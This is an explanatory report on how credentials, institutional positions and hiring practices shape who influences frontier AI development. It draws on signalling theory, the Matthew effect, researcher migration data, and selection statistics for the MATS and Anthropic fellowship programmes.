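# How credentials and institutional position shape influence over AI development

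## What credentials, position and influence mean in AI

Many people shape artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers choose which methods to try, executives choose which systems to release and to whom, and governments decide what companies must do before and after a release. But few people are close to the most important decisions, because only a few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies are called frontier labs. Some of the people close to these decisions have doctorates or scientific prizes, some have a board seat or a ministry post, and a few have neither credentials nor position but became known for something they built or wrote. Economists and sociologists developed most of the ideas needed to compare these routes to influence long before frontier labs existed.

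### The terms

A credential is a formal or public mark of competence that others can check without judging the work. Degrees and prizes are credentials, and so is having a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, since a recruiter can look up the acceptance without reading the paper. Authors at such conferences can come from anywhere and need no university post, as Shevlane notes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. This makes conference acceptance open to people who lack other credentials.

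An institutional position is a role in an organisation that brings authority, resources or information. For example, a research post at a frontier lab lets someone see unreleased models and use a share of the company's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Many credentials and positions come from gatekeepers, the people or bodies that decide who gets hired, funded, published or heard.

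The release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 illustrates the remaining terms. AI researchers normally publish their code and models promptly, but OpenAI's staff worried about misuse, and the company released GPT-2 in stages, holding back the more capable versions at first. OpenAI's management had formal authority over the release, meaning the legal or organisational right to make the decision. An undergraduate who reproduced the model lacked that right but had leverage, the power to cause problems for those who decide, because a staged release achieves little once somebody else publishes an equivalent model. Influence is a change in what people build, release or require that would not have happened, or not in the same way, without a given person or group. The staff who warned about misuse had influence if OpenAI would have released all versions promptly without them.

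### Four routes to influence

The most direct way to affect AI development is to build the systems. Shevlane describes a typical project in which researchers train a model with familiar techniques plus one change, compare it with similar models on standard tasks, and put the code online. Anyone can then adopt the change, and developers far from the original team can adapt the model for their own software.

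A company's researchers build its systems, but other people decide what the company does with them. OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online platform it controlled instead of letting them download the model. That was a business decision as much as a scientific one, and it determined who could study the system and how closely.

Another way to influence AI development is to set or enforce rules. Parliaments and regulators do this by law, but private bodies make rules too. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work, and it could reject papers that did not meet its demands.

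Finally, a person can persuade someone who does any of these things. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) questioned twelve decision makers in North America and Europe. One was a senator who relies on interest groups to understand issues he has no time to study. He checks their claims, asks them who disagrees, and discounts a group's view if he finds that the group left out a major objection. This procedure doesn't require the persuader to have a degree, although getting an appointment with him might.

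### Why evaluators use credentials

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage first and learns the worker's productivity later, sometimes much later. Until then, the employer can see only the worker's attributes. Spence used "indices" for attributes that people cannot change at will, such as age, and "signals" for those they can acquire by spending money, time or effort, such as education.

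An employer can use a signal to tell able workers from others only if it costs able workers less to acquire. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would have the same reason to acquire it. In Spence's example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more able worker is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less able worker *y* and the more able worker *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Suppose that a degree takes 1.5 units of education, and that the employer pays 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to anyone without one.

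| | Less able applicant | More able applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the employer | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of the degree | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Wage minus cost, with the degree | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Wage without the degree | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | No degree | Degree |

Each applicant chooses the better option for themselves, and the employer finds that graduates are worth 2 and the others 1. This matches what the employer assumed when setting pay, so the pay policy stays. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts applicants the same way. Below 1, the less able would also take the degree, and above 2, even the more able would not.

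Education in this example only sorts people, without teaching them anything, and the sorting can be wasteful. If half the applicants belonged to each group and no one could signal, the employer would pay everybody the average, 1.5. Both groups end up with less than that in the table, as Spence pointed out. The employer would also never learn from its own hires that a requirement of 1.1 would have sorted people as well as one of 1.9.

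A doctorate does teach people things, so its value to a lab is part training and part signal. Spence also observed that a signal can work for one kind of job and fail for another. A doctorate in machine learning may help predict who will run experiments well but not who will make a good company director.

AI writing tools can make a written signal of ability less informative by reducing the effort needed to produce it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. Before the tools spread, sending a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Applicants who sent more tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the work successfully, but this link disappeared after the tools spread. When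 Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with no written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined how employers on the same platform behaved after it introduced its own writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score rose by 22%. Overall hiring and wages did not measurably change in the following five months of data, so the simulated losses describe an extreme case that had not yet occurred. Short freelance contracts also differ greatly from research posts. Still, the shift towards reputation is what Spence's reasoning would suggest. When one signal becomes easy to produce, evaluators rely more on signals that are harder to fake.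 Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

### The Matthew effect

Unlike the degree in Spence's example, reputation changes what its holder can do next. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and their unknown co-authors too little. The same happened when a famous and an obscure scientist independently made the same discovery. Merton named this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which the haves receive more and the have-nots lose what they had.

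Credit then brings resources. An honoured scientist gets larger facilities, which make it easier to produce further results and earn more honour. In AI, a researcher's well-known paper might lead to a job at a frontier lab, where access to the company's compute makes another well-known paper more likely. Two people of equal ability can end up with very different recognition and resources because people noticed an early success by one of them.

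Merton thought the effect did some good. Scientists cannot read everything, so they use authors' names to help decide what deserves attention. In one study of psychologists, the author's name accounted for 15% to 23% of their choices of what to read. Sound results also spread faster when their author is famous. But good work by unknown people may go unread, and reviewers may show status bias, judging the same work differently depending on who produced it.

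Merton's evidence was suggestive but incomplete. The laureates' account carries some weight because they were testifying against their own interest, but he conceded that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees favour famous authors. He also reported that six American universities had produced 22% of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the doctorate holders who later won Nobel prizes. This is consistent with accumulating advantage, but equally consistent with those universities having admitted the most promising students.

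### Doing the work and discussing it

Credentials also don't show what kind of expertise a person has. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the science of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. Collins used himself as the first example, because he was not a physicist but, after years among gravitational-wave physicists, could argue technical points with the director of their largest project. An engineer who trains language models has contributory expertise. A policy adviser who has never trained one but reads the papers and can question the engineer closely may have interactional expertise.

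In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans argue that someone immersed in a field's talk, such as an adviser, can come to understand its practice as well as practitioners do, for the purpose of making technical judgements. They call the strongest form of this claim a bold conjecture. It is hard to test because the researcher must show that the person learned from conversation alone. They add that such understanding decays without continued contact with practitioners, which matters especially in AI, where techniques can change within months.

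Formal qualifications do not closely match either kind of expertise. When fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, local farmers knew more in some respects than the government's scientists about how sheep and rainwater behaved there. But the farmers had no certificates, and the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans call such people experience-based experts, and also argue that scientists speaking outside their own specialism have no more technical authority than other citizens. On that view, a prize for work on neural networks lends weight to the winner's opinion on how networks learn, but not by itself to their opinion on employment or arms control.

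As Collins and Evans note, politicians often have to make decisions before scientists reach a consensus, so they must choose their experts while the experts still disagree. Credentials are one of the few things politicians can check before deciding.

### Feedback-driven and credentialed research

Evaluators have less need to look at a researcher's credentials when they can test the work itself. In feedback-driven research, people judge work mainly by quick tests of results, such as whether a method improves a model or an experiment replicates. In credentialed research, direct tests are slow or missing, so people rely largely on degrees, venues, affiliations and references. Most projects fall between the two.

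In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that feedback becomes very fast when researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in open challenges with a common task, an agreed score and a public leaderboard. Where all three hold, a stranger can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho thinks machine learning has gone further in this direction than any other field. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, likewise attributes modern AI mostly to repeated trial and measurement, with theoretical understanding lagging behind. Shared data, shared code and open challenges give an unknown person a real chance, because a method's score doesn't depend on who wrote it.

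Other questions about AI allow no such test. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how easily people can evaluate it. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend.) Tasks with a numerical score to improve are the easiest to judge. Ordinary experimental science is harder, though people have a good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research is the hardest, because evaluators can only think it through. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, which have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Arguments about what machines far more capable than today's would do are mostly conceptual, so readers who cannot test them have more reason to ask who is making them.

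Quick tests still leave gatekeepers in place, because somebody chooses the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites evidence that AI research has concentrated on a few benchmarks, or standard tests, which a few powerful institutions supply. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and profit from their adoption. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how this style of evaluation helped to steer the field towards ever-larger deep learning models. In a passage quoted in the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they argue that when only record scores lead to high-status publications, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. A newcomer can therefore get attention with a good score but still have to compete on terms that incumbents set.

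### Judging a claim of influence

Four questions, put to each case, keep the parts of a claim about influence separate:

1. What did the people hold? The answer may be a degree, a prize, a publication, a post, or none of these.
2. What gave them access? An adviser with a doctorate may owe the meeting to a former colleague.
3. What outcome changed? Press attention does not count unless a system, a release or a rule came out differently.
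4. What would probably have happened without them?

The evidence is skewed because it leaves out some people. One problem is survivorship bias, since the people whose stories are easy to find are mostly those who succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people without a degree and 100 people with doctorates try to enter AI research, and 10 from each group become well known. A list of famous researchers would contain as many people without degrees as with doctorates, even though those with doctorates were ten times as likely to succeed. Lists of honours also leave out people who merited them. Merton noted that the French Academy has only 40 seats and that Descartes, Molière and Proust never had one. He called their position the forty-first chair. Spence described people who don't apply for a job because they expect rejection, so the employer never sees the evidence that might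 have corrected its beliefs.

The second weakness is that holding a post does not prove that its holder changed anything. Most of the twelve decision makers Mackenzie and colleagues questioned felt able to bring about change in their organisations, and some with relatively little power felt about as empowered as their seniors. These self-reports cannot establish what any of them changed.

Even a real achievement might have happened without the person credited with it. Merton reported that the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently. Science would probably have had each of them without him, though it took 30 other people to match his share. Donoho argues similarly that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, equal investment in other AI methods would have improved them too, and the story would have had "different stars". He points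 to a later design that could have matched deep learning's breakthrough result in that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest. But he presents this as his opinion, and no one can check what decades of investment in the alternative would have produced.

It is easier to tell whether a tool or a person changed an outcome when there is a comparison group. Cui and colleagues could compare freelancers who had the writing tool with freelancers who did not. Nobody can rerun a board vote without one of the directors, so evidence of that director's influence has to be indirect, such as what the board had planned before the director spoke, or what a rival company without such a person did at the same time.

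## Who frontier AI companies hire

Frontier labs employ researchers, engineers, salespeople, lawyers and policy staff. A fairly small group of the researchers and engineers decide how to train the models, choosing the data and running the experiments that show which methods work. An outsider can criticise a released model or campaign for a law about it, but has little say in how the next one is trained. Hiring therefore largely determines who can influence AI by building it.

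### What a lab job gives access to

Large models need more compute than almost any university can buy. In 2021, industry produced 96% of the biggest AI models, up from 11% in 2010, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models. In Canada, academic demand for machine-learning chips had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the national research computing platform could meet only 20% of it. These figures predate ChatGPT, but professors leaving for industry labs in 2026 still cite compute as a main reason.

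In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Frazier (2026) point out that OpenAI's researchers also work with models months ahead of the best public ones. For the median researcher there, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. If so, a lab job makes a researcher more productive as well as better informed, which adds to the accumulating advantage Merton described.

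Most jobs that frontier AI companies advertise are not research jobs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles at several labs in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. These shares show what the companies were looking for, not who works there, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Still, someone hired to help banks install a lab's software is unlikely to affect how the lab trains a model.

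### The move from universities to companies

Companies have drawn AI researchers out of universities for more than a decade. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019. At the 99th percentile, researchers' pay in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while pay at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures exclude unexercised stock options, so the gap was probably wider.

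New graduates have moved in the same direction, although estimates differ. Brookings reports that industry recruited nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covers published computer scientists in all specialisms and many countries, and reports a smaller shift. Three years after finishing their doctorates, 39% of the 2005 graduates worked in industry, compared with 53% of the 2020 graduates.

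Established professors are also leaving for AI companies. A rough count by The Atlantic in 2026 found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr). The Information reported that Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta in July 2026 and that Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave, as summarised in 张 (Zhang), *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who go on leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

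Frontier AI labs now recruit well beyond computer science. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award. Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026). Two professors at Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this academic year, and its dean, Sarah Soule, worries about losing faculty to the labs (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

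Some researchers have held university and company posts at the same time instead of choosing between them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all allowed this before ChatGPT's release. Some professors reported no change in how common these joint posts are, while one at New York University said competition for staff had made them rarer (Fortune, 2025).

Researchers who move to companies share less of what they find. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with academics who changed universities, so that both groups were willing to move. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than the comparison group and obtaining about six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues made a similar comparison and estimated that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because researchers join the largest technology companies instead of taking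 academic posts. They treat the number with caution because some researchers may publish more than usual just before a move to attract an offer, which would make the later drop look too large.

Chandar and Frazier, who chose to stay at their universities, call the concentration of AI expertise inside companies the "Silicon Tower". They argue that as professors and students leave, society risks losing the expertise to govern what the labs build. The economists whom Google and Anthropic hired will produce research for decision-makers in business and government, but some observers told Tiku that company backing can distort how researchers approach their work.

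The same facts also support joining a lab. An outside expert sees each model months late and has too little compute to test many claims about it. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind, she said that she needed its data, compute and budget for research on the safety of the most capable models. Whether a person has more influence inside a lab or outside depends partly on who would take their place. A lab that fails to recruit one capable engineer can usually hire another, whereas a university that loses its only specialist in AI and labour markets may have no one to advise legislators on the subject. Someone with very rare skills could have more influence inside a lab, because the lab would struggle to find a substitute.

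### Stated requirements and actual hires

Labs do not usually formally require a doctorate. Anthropic's 2025 job advertisements, for instance, asked for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. But Miserocchi and colleagues note that industry advertisements for research scientists often list publications as a preferred qualification, and most people who publish at computer science conferences have been through graduate school.

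Public data on the credentials of lab staff are poor. The best-known figure comes from an unofficial list of 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team, which a social media user posted in 2025 and attributed to an anonymous employee. About 75% had doctorates, and 70% were researchers, according to NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed*. The team's reported pay of $10 million to $100 million a year is unusually high, so its members may not resemble a typical lab's staff.

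Even if the list is accurate, it does not show that a doctorate improved anyone's chances. Suppose that a lab considers *N* people and hires *H* of them. Let *a* be the share of candidates with a doctorate and *s* the share of hires with one. A candidate with a doctorate then has a chance of *sH*/(*aN*), and a candidate without one has a chance of (1 − *s*)*H*/((1 − *a*)*N*). Dividing the first by the second removes *N* and *H*:

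ratio of hiring chances = *s*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to an imaginary lab that hires 40 of 1,000 candidates. In every row, 30 of the 40 hires have doctorates, the same 75% share as on the Meta list.

| Candidates with a doctorate (*a*) | Chance with a doctorate | Chance without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 1.3% | 9 |
| 56% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 4% | 4% | 1 |
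| 90% | 3.3% | 10% | 0.33 |

The same 75% is compatible with a large advantage for people with doctorates, no advantage, or a disadvantage. The true value of *a* is unknown. The 56% in the second row is the share of published computer scientists in Miserocchi and colleagues' data who report a doctorate. Lab applicants may be quite different, since many have published nothing.

Even if we knew *a*, we still wouldn't know the reason. People with doctorates have usually spent years running experiments and have more papers. A lab that ignored degrees and judged applicants only by their experiments and papers could still end up hiring mostly people with doctorates.

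### Alec Radford and Chris Olah

Frontier AI companies do not always require a doctorate. Alec Radford, a well-known researcher, had none when he joined OpenAI in 2016. He had co-founded Indico, a machine learning start-up in Boston, and was the first author of a 2015 paper on DCGAN, a neural network design that made image generators much more stable to train. He and his co-authors, one of whom worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, released their code so other researchers could check the result. ICLR, a leading AI conference, accepted the paper.

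At OpenAI, Radford was the first author of the papers on GPT and GPT-2, the first two language models in the series that led to ChatGPT. The general method would probably have spread without him. Other groups were already training networks on large amounts of text before adapting them to particular tasks, and Google released BERT, which was built on a similar idea, about four months after GPT. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have committed to language models as early as it did without him.

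Chris Olah has no university degree. He left the University of Toronto and in 2012 received a Thiel Fellowship, which paid young people $100,000 to work on their own projects instead of studying. In 2014 he was writing blog posts that used careful diagrams to explain how neural networks represent data. Google's AI research group took him on as an intern and later as a researcher. He then went to OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic has invested heavily in this research. It might have invested less without a founder who specialised in it, though there is no good way to check.

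Radford and Olah could both show work that an employer could judge directly. Radford also had a paper accepted at ICLR and Olah had a selective fellowship, so neither lacked credentials altogether. Their cases are also about ten years old. When Radford joined OpenAI, it was less than a year old and had far fewer applicants than it has now. Nobody has counted the people who wrote good blog posts or released useful code and never heard from a lab.

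### Publications and well-known advisers

The evidence is stronger for conference papers than for degrees. ICLR publishes rejected submissions and referees' scores as well as accepted papers, so Miserocchi and colleagues could compare authors whose papers were about equally good. They tracked where about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 later worked, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referees' ratings, age, education and previous jobs.

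Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Acceptance also made them 10 points more likely to join one of the conference's sponsors within three years. In the wider data, publishing AI papers was associated with moves to top firms even among people without a doctorate.

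Since the comparison holds the referees' ratings constant, part of the benefit seems to come from acceptance itself rather than the quality of the research. This is close to a signal in Spence's sense. But conference editors might notice strengths that the scores miss, in which case the accepted papers really were better. Another possible explanation is that authors meet recruiters when they present their papers at the conference. The study's "top firms" were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so the results cover Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

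Publications may distinguish candidates less well as AI conferences grow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* still treats NeurIPS authors as the field's elite, but the conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025. A lab hiring a few dozen people needs another way to choose among them.

One way to study who frontier AI companies hire is to look at who trained their employees. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies about 2,000 of the world's most cited AI scientists, roughly the top 0.2% of authors in each of ten subfields. It then traces about 22,000 of these scientists' graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who found work in the United States.

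Most of these students, who had famous advisers, worked outside the largest technology companies, and many went to manufacturers, consultancies, banks or universities. But among those in industry, the share at big technology companies rose from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023. Baviskar and colleagues also grouped people by career path. In one group, made up mainly of young engineers, about 82% began at a big technology company, and a similar share worked at one in the most recent records.

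Firms that hired these students were 8% to 13% more productive, after adjusting for lasting differences between firms, and the gap widened over time. The students may not have caused this gap, because a firm's recent decision to invest in AI could lead it to hire experts and also raise its productivity in other ways. The productivity data also cover only publicly listed companies, so they cannot show what a famous scientist's student contributes at privately held AI start-ups such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

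### One job title for many ranks

Job titles inside the labs often don't indicate a person's experience or authority. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a "member of technical staff" can be a former senior vice president or someone who has just finished an internship. Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, cites figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs showing that about 30% of OpenAI's staff, 33% of Anthropic's and 75% of those at the newer Thinking Machines Lab have the title. Older companies such as Oracle also use it, but usually add a word such as "senior" or "principal".

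Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economic analyst at Revelio, offered several guesses about why the labs give researchers and engineers a common title. The labs may want researchers to do engineering and engineers to do research, and sharing a title avoids drawing a line between them. It may also encourage people to think of themselves as working on one product, and make it harder for a rival to tell from a LinkedIn profile who does what.

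Wilkie-Rogers understands from talking to people at Anthropic that employees there still have internal levels and pay bands, even if outsiders cannot see them. A shared title might make it easier for a junior engineer to challenge a senior one in a meeting, but it does not give them equal authority. It also leaves outsiders, such as journalists or government officials looking for an informed opinion, with one less clue about whether a person helped to make a decision or only heard about it.

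### The gender gap

Men took 82% of new "member of technical staff" jobs in the United States in 2025, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*. Women made up 26% of hires for all AI roles and about half of hires for other roles. Within AI, the best-paid jobs tended to have the most men. The median advertised pay for a member of technical staff was $223,000 in 2026. For data annotators, who label examples for training AI, it was $51,000, and about half of those hired were women.

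Part of the gap reflects who is available to hire. Akcigit and colleagues found that the female share of AI researchers in American universities rose from 16% in the early 2000s to 29% by about 2020. In industry it rose only from 19% to 23%, so companies started with a larger share of women than universities and ended with a smaller one.

Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance at ICLR raised male students' chance of moving to a top technology firm but not of getting a tenure-track academic job, while the opposite was true for female students. The women may have received fewer offers from companies, preferred universities, or expected worse treatment in industry. Data on where people ended up cannot separate these explanations because they do not include the offers people turned down. Whatever the reason, women had less chance to take part in decisions made only inside companies.

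### Lab experience as a credential

Labs may now learn more from a researcher's previous employer than from a degree or a list of papers. The leaked Meta list gives some support for this. About 40% of the people on it came from OpenAI and 20% from Google DeepMind. Another 15% came from Scale AI, whose former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, led the new team. People at OpenAI and DeepMind must be a small share of everyone who would want such a job. If they were 10% of the people Meta considered, then by the formula above their chance of being hired was 13.5 times that of anyone else. But Meta approached many of its recruits itself, so the pool it considered already reflects a decision to look at rival labs first.

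Data on staff movements show the same habit on a larger scale. Zeki Data, a British company, uses public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60% of the tracked staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1.

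Lab employment is easy to confirm and shows that another demanding employer once hired the person. It is also becoming more useful as other evidence disappears. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months and reviewing others more strictly. Researchers who cannot publish their best work have less to show a new employer, who must then rely more on where they worked and what their former colleagues say about them.

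Some of these moves have simpler explanations. Much of what people learn by training very large models is not written down, so a lab that recruits from a rival may want that knowledge, and not just see the rival's name as a sign of ability. Friendship and loyalty also matter. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Axios noted that month that one or two important hires can attract more, and that a prominent departure can lead to others. In such cases, having a colleague already at the company may help a candidate more than a former employer's name does.

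Frontier labs are growing too fast to hire only people who have already worked at one. Nolan reports that research and engineering staff have increased by about 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022 and by 152% a year at Anthropic. Hiring from one another would not increase the labs' total staff, so many new employees must come from universities, other technology companies and start-ups, or through fellowships that let people without research experience show what they can do. Previous lab experience probably matters most for the few senior jobs that involve directing research. It also gives people more bargaining power, because they can easily find work at a competitor.

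## Training researchers without a doctorate: MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Fellowships let people with no doctorate, publications or lab experience try AI research and show an employer the results. Two of the best known are MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit program, and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Both pay people to do supervised research for a few months, mostly in AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Neither requires a doctorate, but MATS offered places to only 5.7% of its applicants in summer 2026.

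### From application to job

Applicants for the winter 2027 round of MATS first described their background, answered some short questions, named two referees and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who passed and wanted to do experimental research then took a three-to-five-hour coding test, a test of research taste (the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing), or both.

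Applicants then ranked the research streams they wanted to join. Each stream has one or more mentors, such as researchers at AI companies, non-profits or universities. Mentors read the applications to their stream, often interviewed applicants or set further tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS used both rankings to decide who received offers.

MATS fellows spend 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, with a mentor and a research manager. The program pays them $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and compute. They can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding and supervision, and more than 80% of those who apply get it. Afterwards they look for research jobs, and some start their own organisations.

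The Anthropic programme has similar steps. According to a May job posting (Anthropic, 2026), applicants go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic's researchers then pitch projects to the successful applicants, who choose one and work on it for four months, aiming for a public result such as a paper. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. They are not employees and mainly use open models and public services, so they miss much of the inside access that makes a lab job valuable.

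Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS helps with visas, and about half its fellows come from abroad.

### Who gets into MATS

The best evidence on selection is a set of 31 short analyses of five MATS cohorts, dated 10 May 2026. They list no author or publisher, but MATS (2026) almost certainly produced them for its own use. They draw on applicants' files and mentors' ratings, recommend changes to the next round, and mention a labelling step by someone called Sanyu, which is also the name of the person who runs the application process at MATS. They openly describe weaknesses in the process, which makes them more credible. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, in which case the figures below come from the tables.

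MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the people who applied for summer 2026:

| Stage | People left | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

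MATS eliminated 1,399 applicants, nearly two-thirds, before any mentor reviewed them. A large language model did most of the grading at this point. For experimental research, MATS combined the model's grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 for experience directly related to the streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. If two applicants got 8 out of 10 for everything else, but one had studied language models and the other ocean currents, the first would score 8 and the second 6.4. Degrees are not part of the formula, although years of doctoral research would presumably raise the grade for research skills.

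The score predicted mentors' choices better than chance. In the whole pool for experimental research, a randomly picked applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly picked applicant whom no stream ranked 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the score itself had kept many of the unranked applicants from reaching mentors. Among applicants who did reach them, the figure was 68%.

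Coding test scores also predicted admission well. In three earlier cohorts, an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, and MATS recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

The data are too limited to support that recommendation, because only people who got in have ratings. Suppose MATS admits anyone whose coding and research marks add up to at least 12 out of 20. A fellow with 4 for coding must have at least 8 for research, while a fellow with 9 for coding needs only 3. The weaker coders would then tend to be the better researchers, and mentors might rate both groups equally even if coding ability matters a great deal. To find out how much it matters, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their coding scores.

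Everything in the application together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. Even these figures are probably too high, because each calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on all of them.

Universities may be no better at predicting who will do well. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American programmes that combine a medical degree with a PhD and found that none of the applicant measures they tested predicted students' performance or later careers. Their data have the same limitation, because the rejected applicants never enrolled.

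### Degrees, papers and jobs

In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programmes, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026. The summer 2026 figures leave a quarter of applicants unclassified. Anthropic says that its fellows need no PhD, papers or experience in machine learning, but gives no breakdown of their degrees.

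By autumn 2026, MATS had 631 alumni and more than 215 publications. Recent cohorts have published less, but they have had less time. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found papers by 26 of the 42 fellows whose last cohort was summer 2024, after about two years, and by 12 of the 87 from winter 2026, after about six months.

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Its latest figure, for everyone who finished before 2026, is 75%. Such figures can include people without a job. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, including 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research.

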